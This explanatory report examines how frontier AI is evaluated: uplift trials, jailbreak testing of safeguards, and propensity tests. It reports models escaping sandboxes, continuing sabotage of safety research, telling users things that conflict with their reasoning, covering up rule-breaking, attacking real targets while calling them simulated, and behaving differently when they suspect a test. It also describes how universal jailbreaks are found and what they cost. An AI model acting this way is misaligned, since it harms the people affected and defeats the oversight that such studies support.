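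The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI access either greatly reducing or greatly increasing the completion rate.

Other results looked better for the models. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. The researchers also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose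 this analysis after they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the overall pattern as a positive but not statistically significant trend.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, people who had the models lost some confidence in them, while people who didn't became more convinced that AI would have helped.

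### Why written plans and laboratory work disagree

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' paper, reported that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Its 57 participants answered biology questions and did coding tasks, all on computers. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models used in that study, the Active Site trial and Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, so newer models can't explain the difference in results.

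The obvious explanation is that a plan leaves out the practical work. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, come only from practice, and biologists call them tacit knowledge. Anthropic concedes that even if its virology protocol had a perfect score, a large gap would remain between the protocol and a working experiment.

The models' mistakes also mattered. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list before starting any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the main problem. But many of the 56 had requested both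 right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate in the laboratory may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

If all 56 had received good advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 23 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right choice may also have been more careful. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

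Differences in scoring also explain part of the disagreement. A written plan earns partial credit, while the laboratory trial's main outcome required success at every core task. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success at each of five steps from 60% to 70%. The average score would rise by ten points. The chance of completing all five steps would more than double, from 8% to 17%, but so few people would finish that a trial of Active Site's size would have only about an even chance of detecting the change.

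Users also differ in how much they can get from a model. In the computer-based study, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have commented on one.

### Statistical power and what a null result means

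A trial can fail to find an effect because there is none or because too few people took part. Suppose the makers of Heron, the invented model, give it to 50 people with no hacking skills, give 50 others only the internet, and ask everyone to break into a practice network. Suppose also that the true success rates are 20% with Heron and 10% without it. The measured difference will vary by chance from trial to trial, with a standard error of

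√(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 14 points. The true difference is only 10 points, or 1.41 standard errors, so luck has to supply the rest. That happens about 29% of the time.

A trial's power is its probability of detecting a real effect. Heron doubles a novice's chance of breaking in, but the trial would miss this effect about seven times in ten. Raising the power to 80% would take about 200 people per group. A small trial that finds an effect also tends to exaggerate it. If five people in the control group succeed, at least 13 in the Heron group must succeed for the result to be significant. The company would then report an uplift of at least 2.6, when the true uplift is 2.

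Now suppose that five people succeed in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +12 points, which includes the true uplift of 10 points. The company might report that it found no uplift, but the result rules out only effects outside that interval. A company should therefore publish the interval and say whether an uplift inside it would be dangerous.

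Hong and colleagues planned their trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference if 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group completed the core tasks. Far fewer people completed them. Based on the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

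Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a difference of 15 points. The trial's result is hard to reconcile with that forecast, since a rough 95% interval for the observed difference runs from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of novices into capable virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence about whether they doubled a very small chance of success, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

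### The same design applied to persuasion

Low success rates are less of a problem when every participant provides a useful measurement. AISI has run much larger experiments on whether AI can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. It measured how far a conversation with a model moved each person's opinion, which every participant can report within minutes and without a laboratory.

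The experiments compared several explanations of what makes a model persuasive. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and better prompts raised it by as much as 27%. A 51% increase would turn an 8-point shift in opinion on a 100-point scale into a shift of about 12 points. Larger models and messages tailored to the individual made less difference, contrary to a common fear. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

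A company that tests only the ordinary version of a model before release could underestimate what a political campaign would achieve by giving the model extra training or prompting it for the campaign's purposes.

A persuasion trial can also use people as the baseline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with random members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. However, all the conversations were in text, so the debaters couldn't use their voice or presence, and people who change their answer on a survey may not change their vote.

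### Cost, ethics and the choice of participants

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR's essay argues that staff are a bigger obstacle than money. The trial's cost falls between those of the two question sets the essay uses for comparison, an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million, but the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

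Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a harmless virus, a written plan or a protective problem such as the crop disease. Each substitute leaves out part of the real task. Active Site, for example, supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and broke the work into separate tasks. An ethics board approved the protocol, and a panel of security and virology experts had to agree before the results were released. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on that panel, but funders had no authority over the design.

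Small pilots can be useful even when they can't support statistical conclusions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with at most ten people, argues for closely watching how people work with a model, because this can reveal where the model's help fails. Rodriguez and colleagues found the wrong materials this way.

Novices are the easiest people to recruit, but trained users may be more worrying because they can ask better questions, catch more errors, and need less help to become dangerous. METR's essay calls for pilot trials with expert teams to start now, but these will be harder to run because experts are scarce, original research has no agreed marking scheme, and the work itself could produce dangerous knowledge.

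### When the model changes before the trial ends

Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, but a serious laboratory trial takes months. Four new frontier models appeared during Active Site's trial, and the researchers gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. The results came out on February 18, 2026, nearly six months after the last session and six days before Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally.

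Anthropic deals with part of this problem by testing early. It ran its trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier version of the model and relied on automated tests to show that the final version had similar abilities. This works if the two versions are close. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic is inconsistent about which version it tested. It first states that it ran all the evaluations in that section on the final version, and later that participants generally used an earlier one. Anthropic also allows itself to skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which saves effort but relies on other tests to identify those models.

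A company can also run a trial on the previous generation of models and extrapolate to the new one. METR's essay proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with automated tests for each model in between. The trials would show how much a model with a given test score helps people. But a single trial provides only one point of comparison, and high test scores had led experts to expect more uplift than the Active Site trial found. Extrapolating with much confidence would take several trials with different models. Meanwhile, developers could put the questions that novices asked in 2025 to each new model, which would show whether the advice had improved, though not whether people could follow it.

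The proposal also assumes that a company can correct a mistake. If a trial finds a danger three months after release, the company can tighten the filters on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Filters take months to build, so METR's essay advises companies to develop and test their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

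## Attempts to break a model's safeguards

Once a company accepts that a model could give dangerous help, or can't rule it out, the risk of releasing it depends on whether people who would misuse that help can get it. Further capability tests won't show this, so companies ask their own staff and outsiders to attack the model's safeguards before criminals do.

### The layers of protection

The innermost layer of safeguards is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Companies also run filters around the model, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They check accounts too, for example by verifying customers' identities or banning users who repeatedly attempt misuse. They can also limit who gets access to the model. A restricted release goes only to chosen customers, while a staged release starts with a small group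 and widens as the company gains confidence in its safeguards.

Filters check the content of a request but usually can't identify its sender. A hospital's security contractor and a gang planning to attack the hospital might both ask for code that exploits the same flaw. Anthropic calls such requests "high-risk dual use". Its filters for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the general public in June 2026, are meant to block all of them until the company has better ways to give access only to legitimate users. The filters also deliberately block many lower-risk requests, so only those that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

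### What testers measure

A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one task, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in an area, so an attacker can reuse it at every step of a long project. The company usually gives testers a list of requests or tasks that it wants blocked. The testers report how many expert hours they needed for a first success and how much of the list the same method then unlocked.

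A test of safeguards needs tasks that the model could complete without them. Anthropic chose cyber tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect Fable 5's safeguards and not a lack of ability.

Testers also measure the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop, but that share depends heavily on who is attacking. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, an unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the model, and it complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message cyber requests. AISI's experts got answers to requests of this kind within a few hours. Both results can be right, because the partner tested what happens when an attacker copies old methods from the internet.

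The last measure is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards wrongly block. It is needed because a filter could stop all misuse by blocking every request, which would make the model useless. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that defenders facing powerful attacks often have to overcorrect and block innocent users. In a test using harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% without a system prompt and 0.49% in Anthropic's own app. But its filters also reroute some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and these presumably don't count as refusals if Opus answers them. Anthropic reports that rerouting happens in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes requests that were correctly blocked, so it is only an upper limit on the rate of mistakes. Most of the rerouting could still be mistaken. If one session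 in 1,000 were a real attempt at misuse, and the filters rerouted 5% of all sessions, including every such attempt, 98% of the rerouted sessions would be harmless.

### How much effort AISI has needed

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. However, between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the longer one required a new method.

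Each of these figures is the time taken by a single search, and luck affects how quickly a search succeeds. If search times were as random as radioactive decay, the times for two equally well-defended models would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in twenty. Expert searches are probably less random than that, so the improvement is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

The strength of safeguards varied. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, contrasted 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some companies' recent models. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much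 work a company puts into its defences.

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards, and it worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but that AISI could not verify how well they worked in the final version, which is the one users received.

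AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June. After an early attack succeeded with single messages, its team spent about two more days extending the attack to longer agent tasks. The extended version sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps, but it could not reliably produce a complete cyberattack. AISI was still working on this version when Anthropic released the model.

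The four times of 10 minutes, 7 hours, 6 hours and two days are hard to compare. AISI warns against treating the Fable 5 result as part of a trend, because its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks. The earlier two results also concerned biology, which is easier to defend than hacking because fewer legitimate users need the blocked answers.

### One model, two releases

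On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations with the same weights. Fable 5 was released to the public with extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that these customers already had Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. The new filters let the company offer the public a model slightly stronger than Mythos Preview two months later.

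Fable 5's cyber filters work in two steps. A detector that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity in all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Without safeguards, Fable 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On another hacking test, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Nobody was trying to hide anything in those attempts, so the result doesn't show whether the filters would resist a deliberate attempt to evade them.

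Anthropic's evidence comes from several versions of the model:

| Evidence | What the testers used | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | Mythos 5, safeguards off | What trusted partners get, and what an attacker would gain by beating the filters |
| AISI's attack on the cyber safeguards | Fable 5, final safeguards | The general release |
| Private contest, 2,000 submissions, no success | Fable 5 | The general release, though with few attempts |
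| Public contest, about 100,000 attempts, two narrow successes | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | The general release, indirectly |
| Automated attacker, 5% of tasks completed | Fable 5 | The general release |

The automated attacker completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards. Anthropic's apps pass blocked users to Opus 4.8, so the filters limit attackers to what the weaker model can do but don't stop them completely.

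The safety of releasing Mythos 5 to partners depends on whether Anthropic chose trustworthy partners and whether they protect their accounts, so the attacks on the filters don't help to judge it. The safety of both releases also depends on the security of the weights, since a thief would get the model without any filters. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't think such states are currently prioritising this.

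### What a thousand hours without a universal jailbreak can show

Anthropic estimates that contestants in the public contest spent on the order of 1,000 hours on their attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports this result alongside the company's statement that its safeguards "are now robust enough for a general release". The contestants were attacking Opus 4.8, protected by filters similar to Fable 5's, although press reports presented the 1,000 hours as a test of Fable 5.

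Even if they had attacked Fable 5, the inference would be weak. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at random, after m hours of work on average. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

e^(−1000/m)

which equals 5% when m is about 334. A thousand unsuccessful hours are therefore compatible with an average of one universal jailbreak every 334 hours. A hundred attackers who each worked ten hours a week would reach that total in less than three days.

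The calculation also wrongly treats all hours as equal. At 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, the average attempt took 36 seconds, so many were probably quick tries. A real attacker might automate attacks through direct software access or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, but contestants couldn't do either. Skilled teams with more time got further. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found a way to make Opus 4.8 exploit a Firefox flaw despite Fable's safeguards, and needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version. It then spent about five more days on AISI's automated technique without finding a universal jailbreak, though an attacker with a single target may need only a narrow one.

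OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the test to a particular kind of adversary with a defined budget. For Fable 5, a defensible claim would be that several expert teams, each working for days, failed to find a universal jailbreak. That roughly matches Anthropic's expectation that its filters will withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether several days is enough depends on what an attacker could do afterwards and how soon Anthropic would notice.

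Whether an attacker would pay to break a model's safeguards depends partly on what other models they could use. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI reports running the same automated attacks on four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. It took $58 to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested, and less than $300 to break Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. A ransomware gang could afford that, but would have little reason to pay it if a model that was cheaper to break could do the job.

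### Attackers have more time, but companies can respond

As with capability tests, outsiders far outnumber the testers and have far more time than the testers had. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* predicts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It argues that safeguards don't have to be unbreakable if jailbreaks are narrow or expensive and the company can quickly detect and stop those that work. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to help with that detection and response.

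The reply is sound within limits, but it makes the speed of detection as important as the strength of the filters. Suppose attackers need 60 days on average to find a universal jailbreak for Heron, the invented model, and its makers take 3 days to notice and fix each one. Attackers then have a working jailbreak about 5% of the time, or 26% if the makers take 21 days. Successful jailbreaks are hard to notice because, by definition, they got past the filters. Outside researchers could help, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that these researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies what they find.

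Fixing a gap in a model's safeguards also helps more against some harms than others. A hacker who needs the model throughout an attack loses its help once the company closes the gap, but someone who has already copied a complete weapons protocol can still use it.

Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government responded to their report with export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. The safeguards had failed, but an attacker would have gained little. Anthropic trained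 a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests, and it restored general access on July 1. Because the model was offline during most of the repair, the episode provides little evidence of how much damage attackers could do while a company repairs a model still in use.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it unlocks, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use.

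### Models that anyone can download

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these protections. People run their own copies, so they can switch off the filters, and the company has no accounts to close and no traffic to monitor. Refusal training comes with the weights, but AISI found that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. The company also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Davies estimated that models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than those kept on companies' own servers. Removing dangerous material from the training data might leave a protection that users can't simply switch off, though AISI considers the evidence for this early.

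Safeguards on the strongest closed models mostly delay misuse, because downloadable models reach similar abilities within months. In 2026, UK AISI found that leading downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the same gap applies to Mythos 5, its partners have about half a year from its release to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

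## Tests of how a model behaves on its own

Filters and refusals protect against people who want to misuse a model. But an AI agent can also do damage while working for an ordinary user, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep or using a password without permission. Propensity tests are meant to measure how often a model does such things without being asked.

### Giving a model the chance to misbehave

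One common design is a simulated workplace with a routine task and either an obstacle or a temptation. Suppose testers ask Heron, the invented model, to compile a sales report from a company database. Heron's login doesn't work for half the records, but a colleague has left an administrator's password in a shared folder. Heron could report the problem, hand in half a report without mentioning it, or use the password. The testers run many such scenarios, and people or a second model read the logs and classify what Heron did. The wording of the task strongly affects what the results show. The testers are partly responsible for a bad result if their prompt demands a full report no matter what. They also learn little about how Heron behaves without a rule against using other people's passwords if every prompt includes one.

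*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Siren gives the agent routine tasks in a sandbox that the testers have deliberately weakened, where something outside the sandbox would help the agent finish. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of these scenarios, but they go on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models did. The failure rate depends on which step counts as a failure. Finding a hole in the sandbox and looking outside is less serious than taking and using a password, though a security team would want to know about both.

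Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in the company's controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Such results don't show how often a model would escape in ordinary use, where most sandboxes are presumably more secure and most tasks give it no such incentive to escape.

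OpenAI built a test for GPT-6 Astra that used difficult or impossible tasks to see whether a model would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on a real incident, so it mostly shows whether the company has fixed that known failure.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company, sometimes on research that threatens its own continued operation. None of the four Claude models that AISI tested sabotaged the research unprompted. If the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, finding no sabotage in 297 of them would still make a true rate of up to about 1% plausible. They aren't a random sample, so the true rate could be higher.

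AISI also tried a harsher version, in which a separate model writes the beginning of a sabotage attempt and the tested model has to take over. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user conflicted with its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI doesn't know why. The situation is artificial, but it could arise in a company where one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

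### Audits, replays and internal activity

Scenarios like these take a long time to write by hand. In an automated audit, one model plays the user, invents situations and tries to draw out bad behavior over a whole conversation, and a second model scores the transcript. *Overview*, a reader's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the audit of that model used about 30 measures and 2,300 sessions.

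Audits have missed important problems. Anthropic acknowledges that in its audit it had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers, where early versions of Mythos Preview behaved worst. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic used an automated assessment to rate the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in AISI's cyber tests that summer.

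Tests can also miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored use of its coding agent, Claude Code, it found clear cases of Mythos Preview covering up rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million transcripts. If the rate were one in a million, an audit of 2,300 sessions would have about a 0.2% chance of including a case.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic by starting from records of real sessions. They cut a record off shortly before a risky decision and have the new model continue from there several times. The files, the half-finished code and the user's vague instructions are all genuine. Anthropic used resampled Claude Code transcripts this way to measure how often Mythos Preview took destructive actions. But a replay covers only situations that earlier models got into, and if the new model acts differently from the original, the testers have to simulate what happens next.

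In the last method, researchers record the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, find patterns linked to an idea such as concealment, and check whether those patterns are active when the model does something it shouldn't. Anthropic analysed unwanted actions by Mythos Preview and found that patterns linked to rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were often active even when the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of them. But the labels are the researchers' interpretation, and a pattern labelled "concealment" might also become active when a model considers hiding something and decides against it.

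OpenAI combines several of these methods. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and auditing agents that search for misbehaviour.

A model's risk also depends on how capable it is and how much unsupervised work it does, so even an accurate rate of misconduct isn't enough to measure it. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but people give it ten times as much unsupervised work, there will be five times as many incidents, and each may do more harm because the model is more capable.

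### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Testers measure it in three main ways. They search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, such as one in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. They can also ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. All the models in AISI's sabotage study could reliably tell the difference when asked. Finally, testers can look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity, which may reveal awareness that the model never writes down.

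Published figures differ in what they count:

| Model | Tester | Share | What the tester counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic | about 29% of transcripts | Internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Anthropic | 43% of transcripts | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice |
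| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 41.1% of samples | Signs of awareness, at high reasoning effort |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release version | AISI | 96% of runs | The model considered that it might be in an evaluation |

The Apollo Research figure comes from the news site Forkast. The 96% figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports it in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

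The 29% and 96% figures can't be compared to measure how evaluation awareness changed between April and December, because the models, testers, scenarios and probably the detection methods were different. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness across its main behavioural test suite, while AISI's figure comes from one pre-release test. Some of the difference may come from how AISI built its scenarios, since a scenario that looks like a test will trigger evaluation awareness in almost any capable model.

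Anthropic's figures from a single method are better evidence of a trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes them from the Mythos 5.2 system card. One model examines the internal activity behind each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to something the model chose to do. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. This rise is much slower than a jump from 29% to 96% would suggest. OpenAI's models seem to be moving in the same direction. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the company has found that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test.

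### Whether good conduct in tests predicts good conduct in use

These figures matter because a model can often recognise a test and may then behave better than it otherwise would. Good conduct in tests is therefore weak evidence of good conduct in use. OpenAI accepts part of this argument and names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

Models behave well in tests on average, with exceptions. Recent Claude models still sometimes reached outside their sandbox, and Mythos Preview sometimes continued another model's sabotage. Such misconduct is informative even if good behavior in a test is not.

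Claims that models recognise tests need care, because a model can consider the possibility that it is in a test without knowing whether it is. Suppose Heron considers this possibility in 96% of test runs and 90% of real jobs. Its suspicion then barely distinguishes tests from real jobs and gives it little reason to behave differently in them, so a study needs to report both rates. AISI's finding that models can tell its scenarios from real use shows that they can do so when prompted, but it doesn't show that they do so unprompted. Models can also mistake real conditions for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation while a faulty setup connected it to the open internet.

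The weakest part of the argument is the claim that recognising a test makes a model behave better. Some evidence suggests that models adapt when someone is watching. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor, and Anthropic's 43% counts only transcripts in which awareness of being tested influenced a choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed or in which direction.

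It isn't obvious whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better or worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated copies of the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. In these copies, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, and attacked them. Suspecting a test may have made its conduct worse. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This makes its remarks about simulation look more like an excuse for the attacks than a cause of them. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model suspects a simulation.

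According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Both explanations could be true. Anthropic still rates the overall risk from Mythos 5.2's misalignment as low, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees.

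A worst-case calculation shows how much the rate of awareness matters. Suppose Heron misbehaves in 1% of test runs, always behaves perfectly when it suspects a test, and never suspects one in real use. All of its misconduct then comes from the runs in which it suspected nothing. If it is suspicious in 29% of runs, it misbehaves in 1% / 0.71, or about 1.4%, of the others, which is not much above the measured 1%. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs, it misbehaves in 1% / 0.04, or 25%, of the others. This is roughly why Anthropic could argue in April that 29% was low enough for it to understand Mythos Preview's behaviour reasonably well. The argument is much weaker for any test in which the model is nearly always suspicious. The calculation assumes that the testers detect every suspicion and that the two groups of runs are otherwise alike. The groups may differ, because a strange, tempting scenario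 probably provokes both suspicion and misconduct.

A model that recognises tests is not necessarily dangerous. Its results can still be accurate if it behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, and Anthropic asks for this consistency in its written principles for Claude. Without evidence of such consistency, testers should put less weight on good results.

### Getting evidence that a suspicious model can't distort

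The most direct response is to make tests harder to recognise. Tools in the test environment should behave as real ones do, because inconsistent output can reveal the test. Replaying real sessions helps for the same reason. But there is a limit to how realistic a propensity test can be, because it has to tempt the model to misbehave. An administrator's password left next to a task that requires it is suspicious in itself, so the scenarios that give a model the clearest chance to misbehave may also be the easiest to recognise.

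Researchers can also find the pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with suspecting a test, suppress it, and run the same scenarios again. If misconduct rises, the suspicion was probably reducing it. Anthropic ran such experiments on Mythos Preview, and they address the question cheema wants answered for Mythos 5.2. But suppressing the pattern may have other effects. If the pattern also supports ordinary caution, the model will behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests.

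Data from real use avoids most of these difficulties, because the model is doing real work. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for an outside customer, which takes significant computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* uses the 29% figure to argue that control should rely mainly on staged release and live monitoring, though pre-release tests are still necessary. However, evidence from real use arrives after the model has had a chance to do harm. Internal use and small pilots provide some of this evidence before general release, but they involve far fewer users and a narrower range of work.

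### Reasoning that monitors can't read

Monitors, which are usually other AI models, read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, a model's written reasoning reveals less when the model can work out more without writing. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best.

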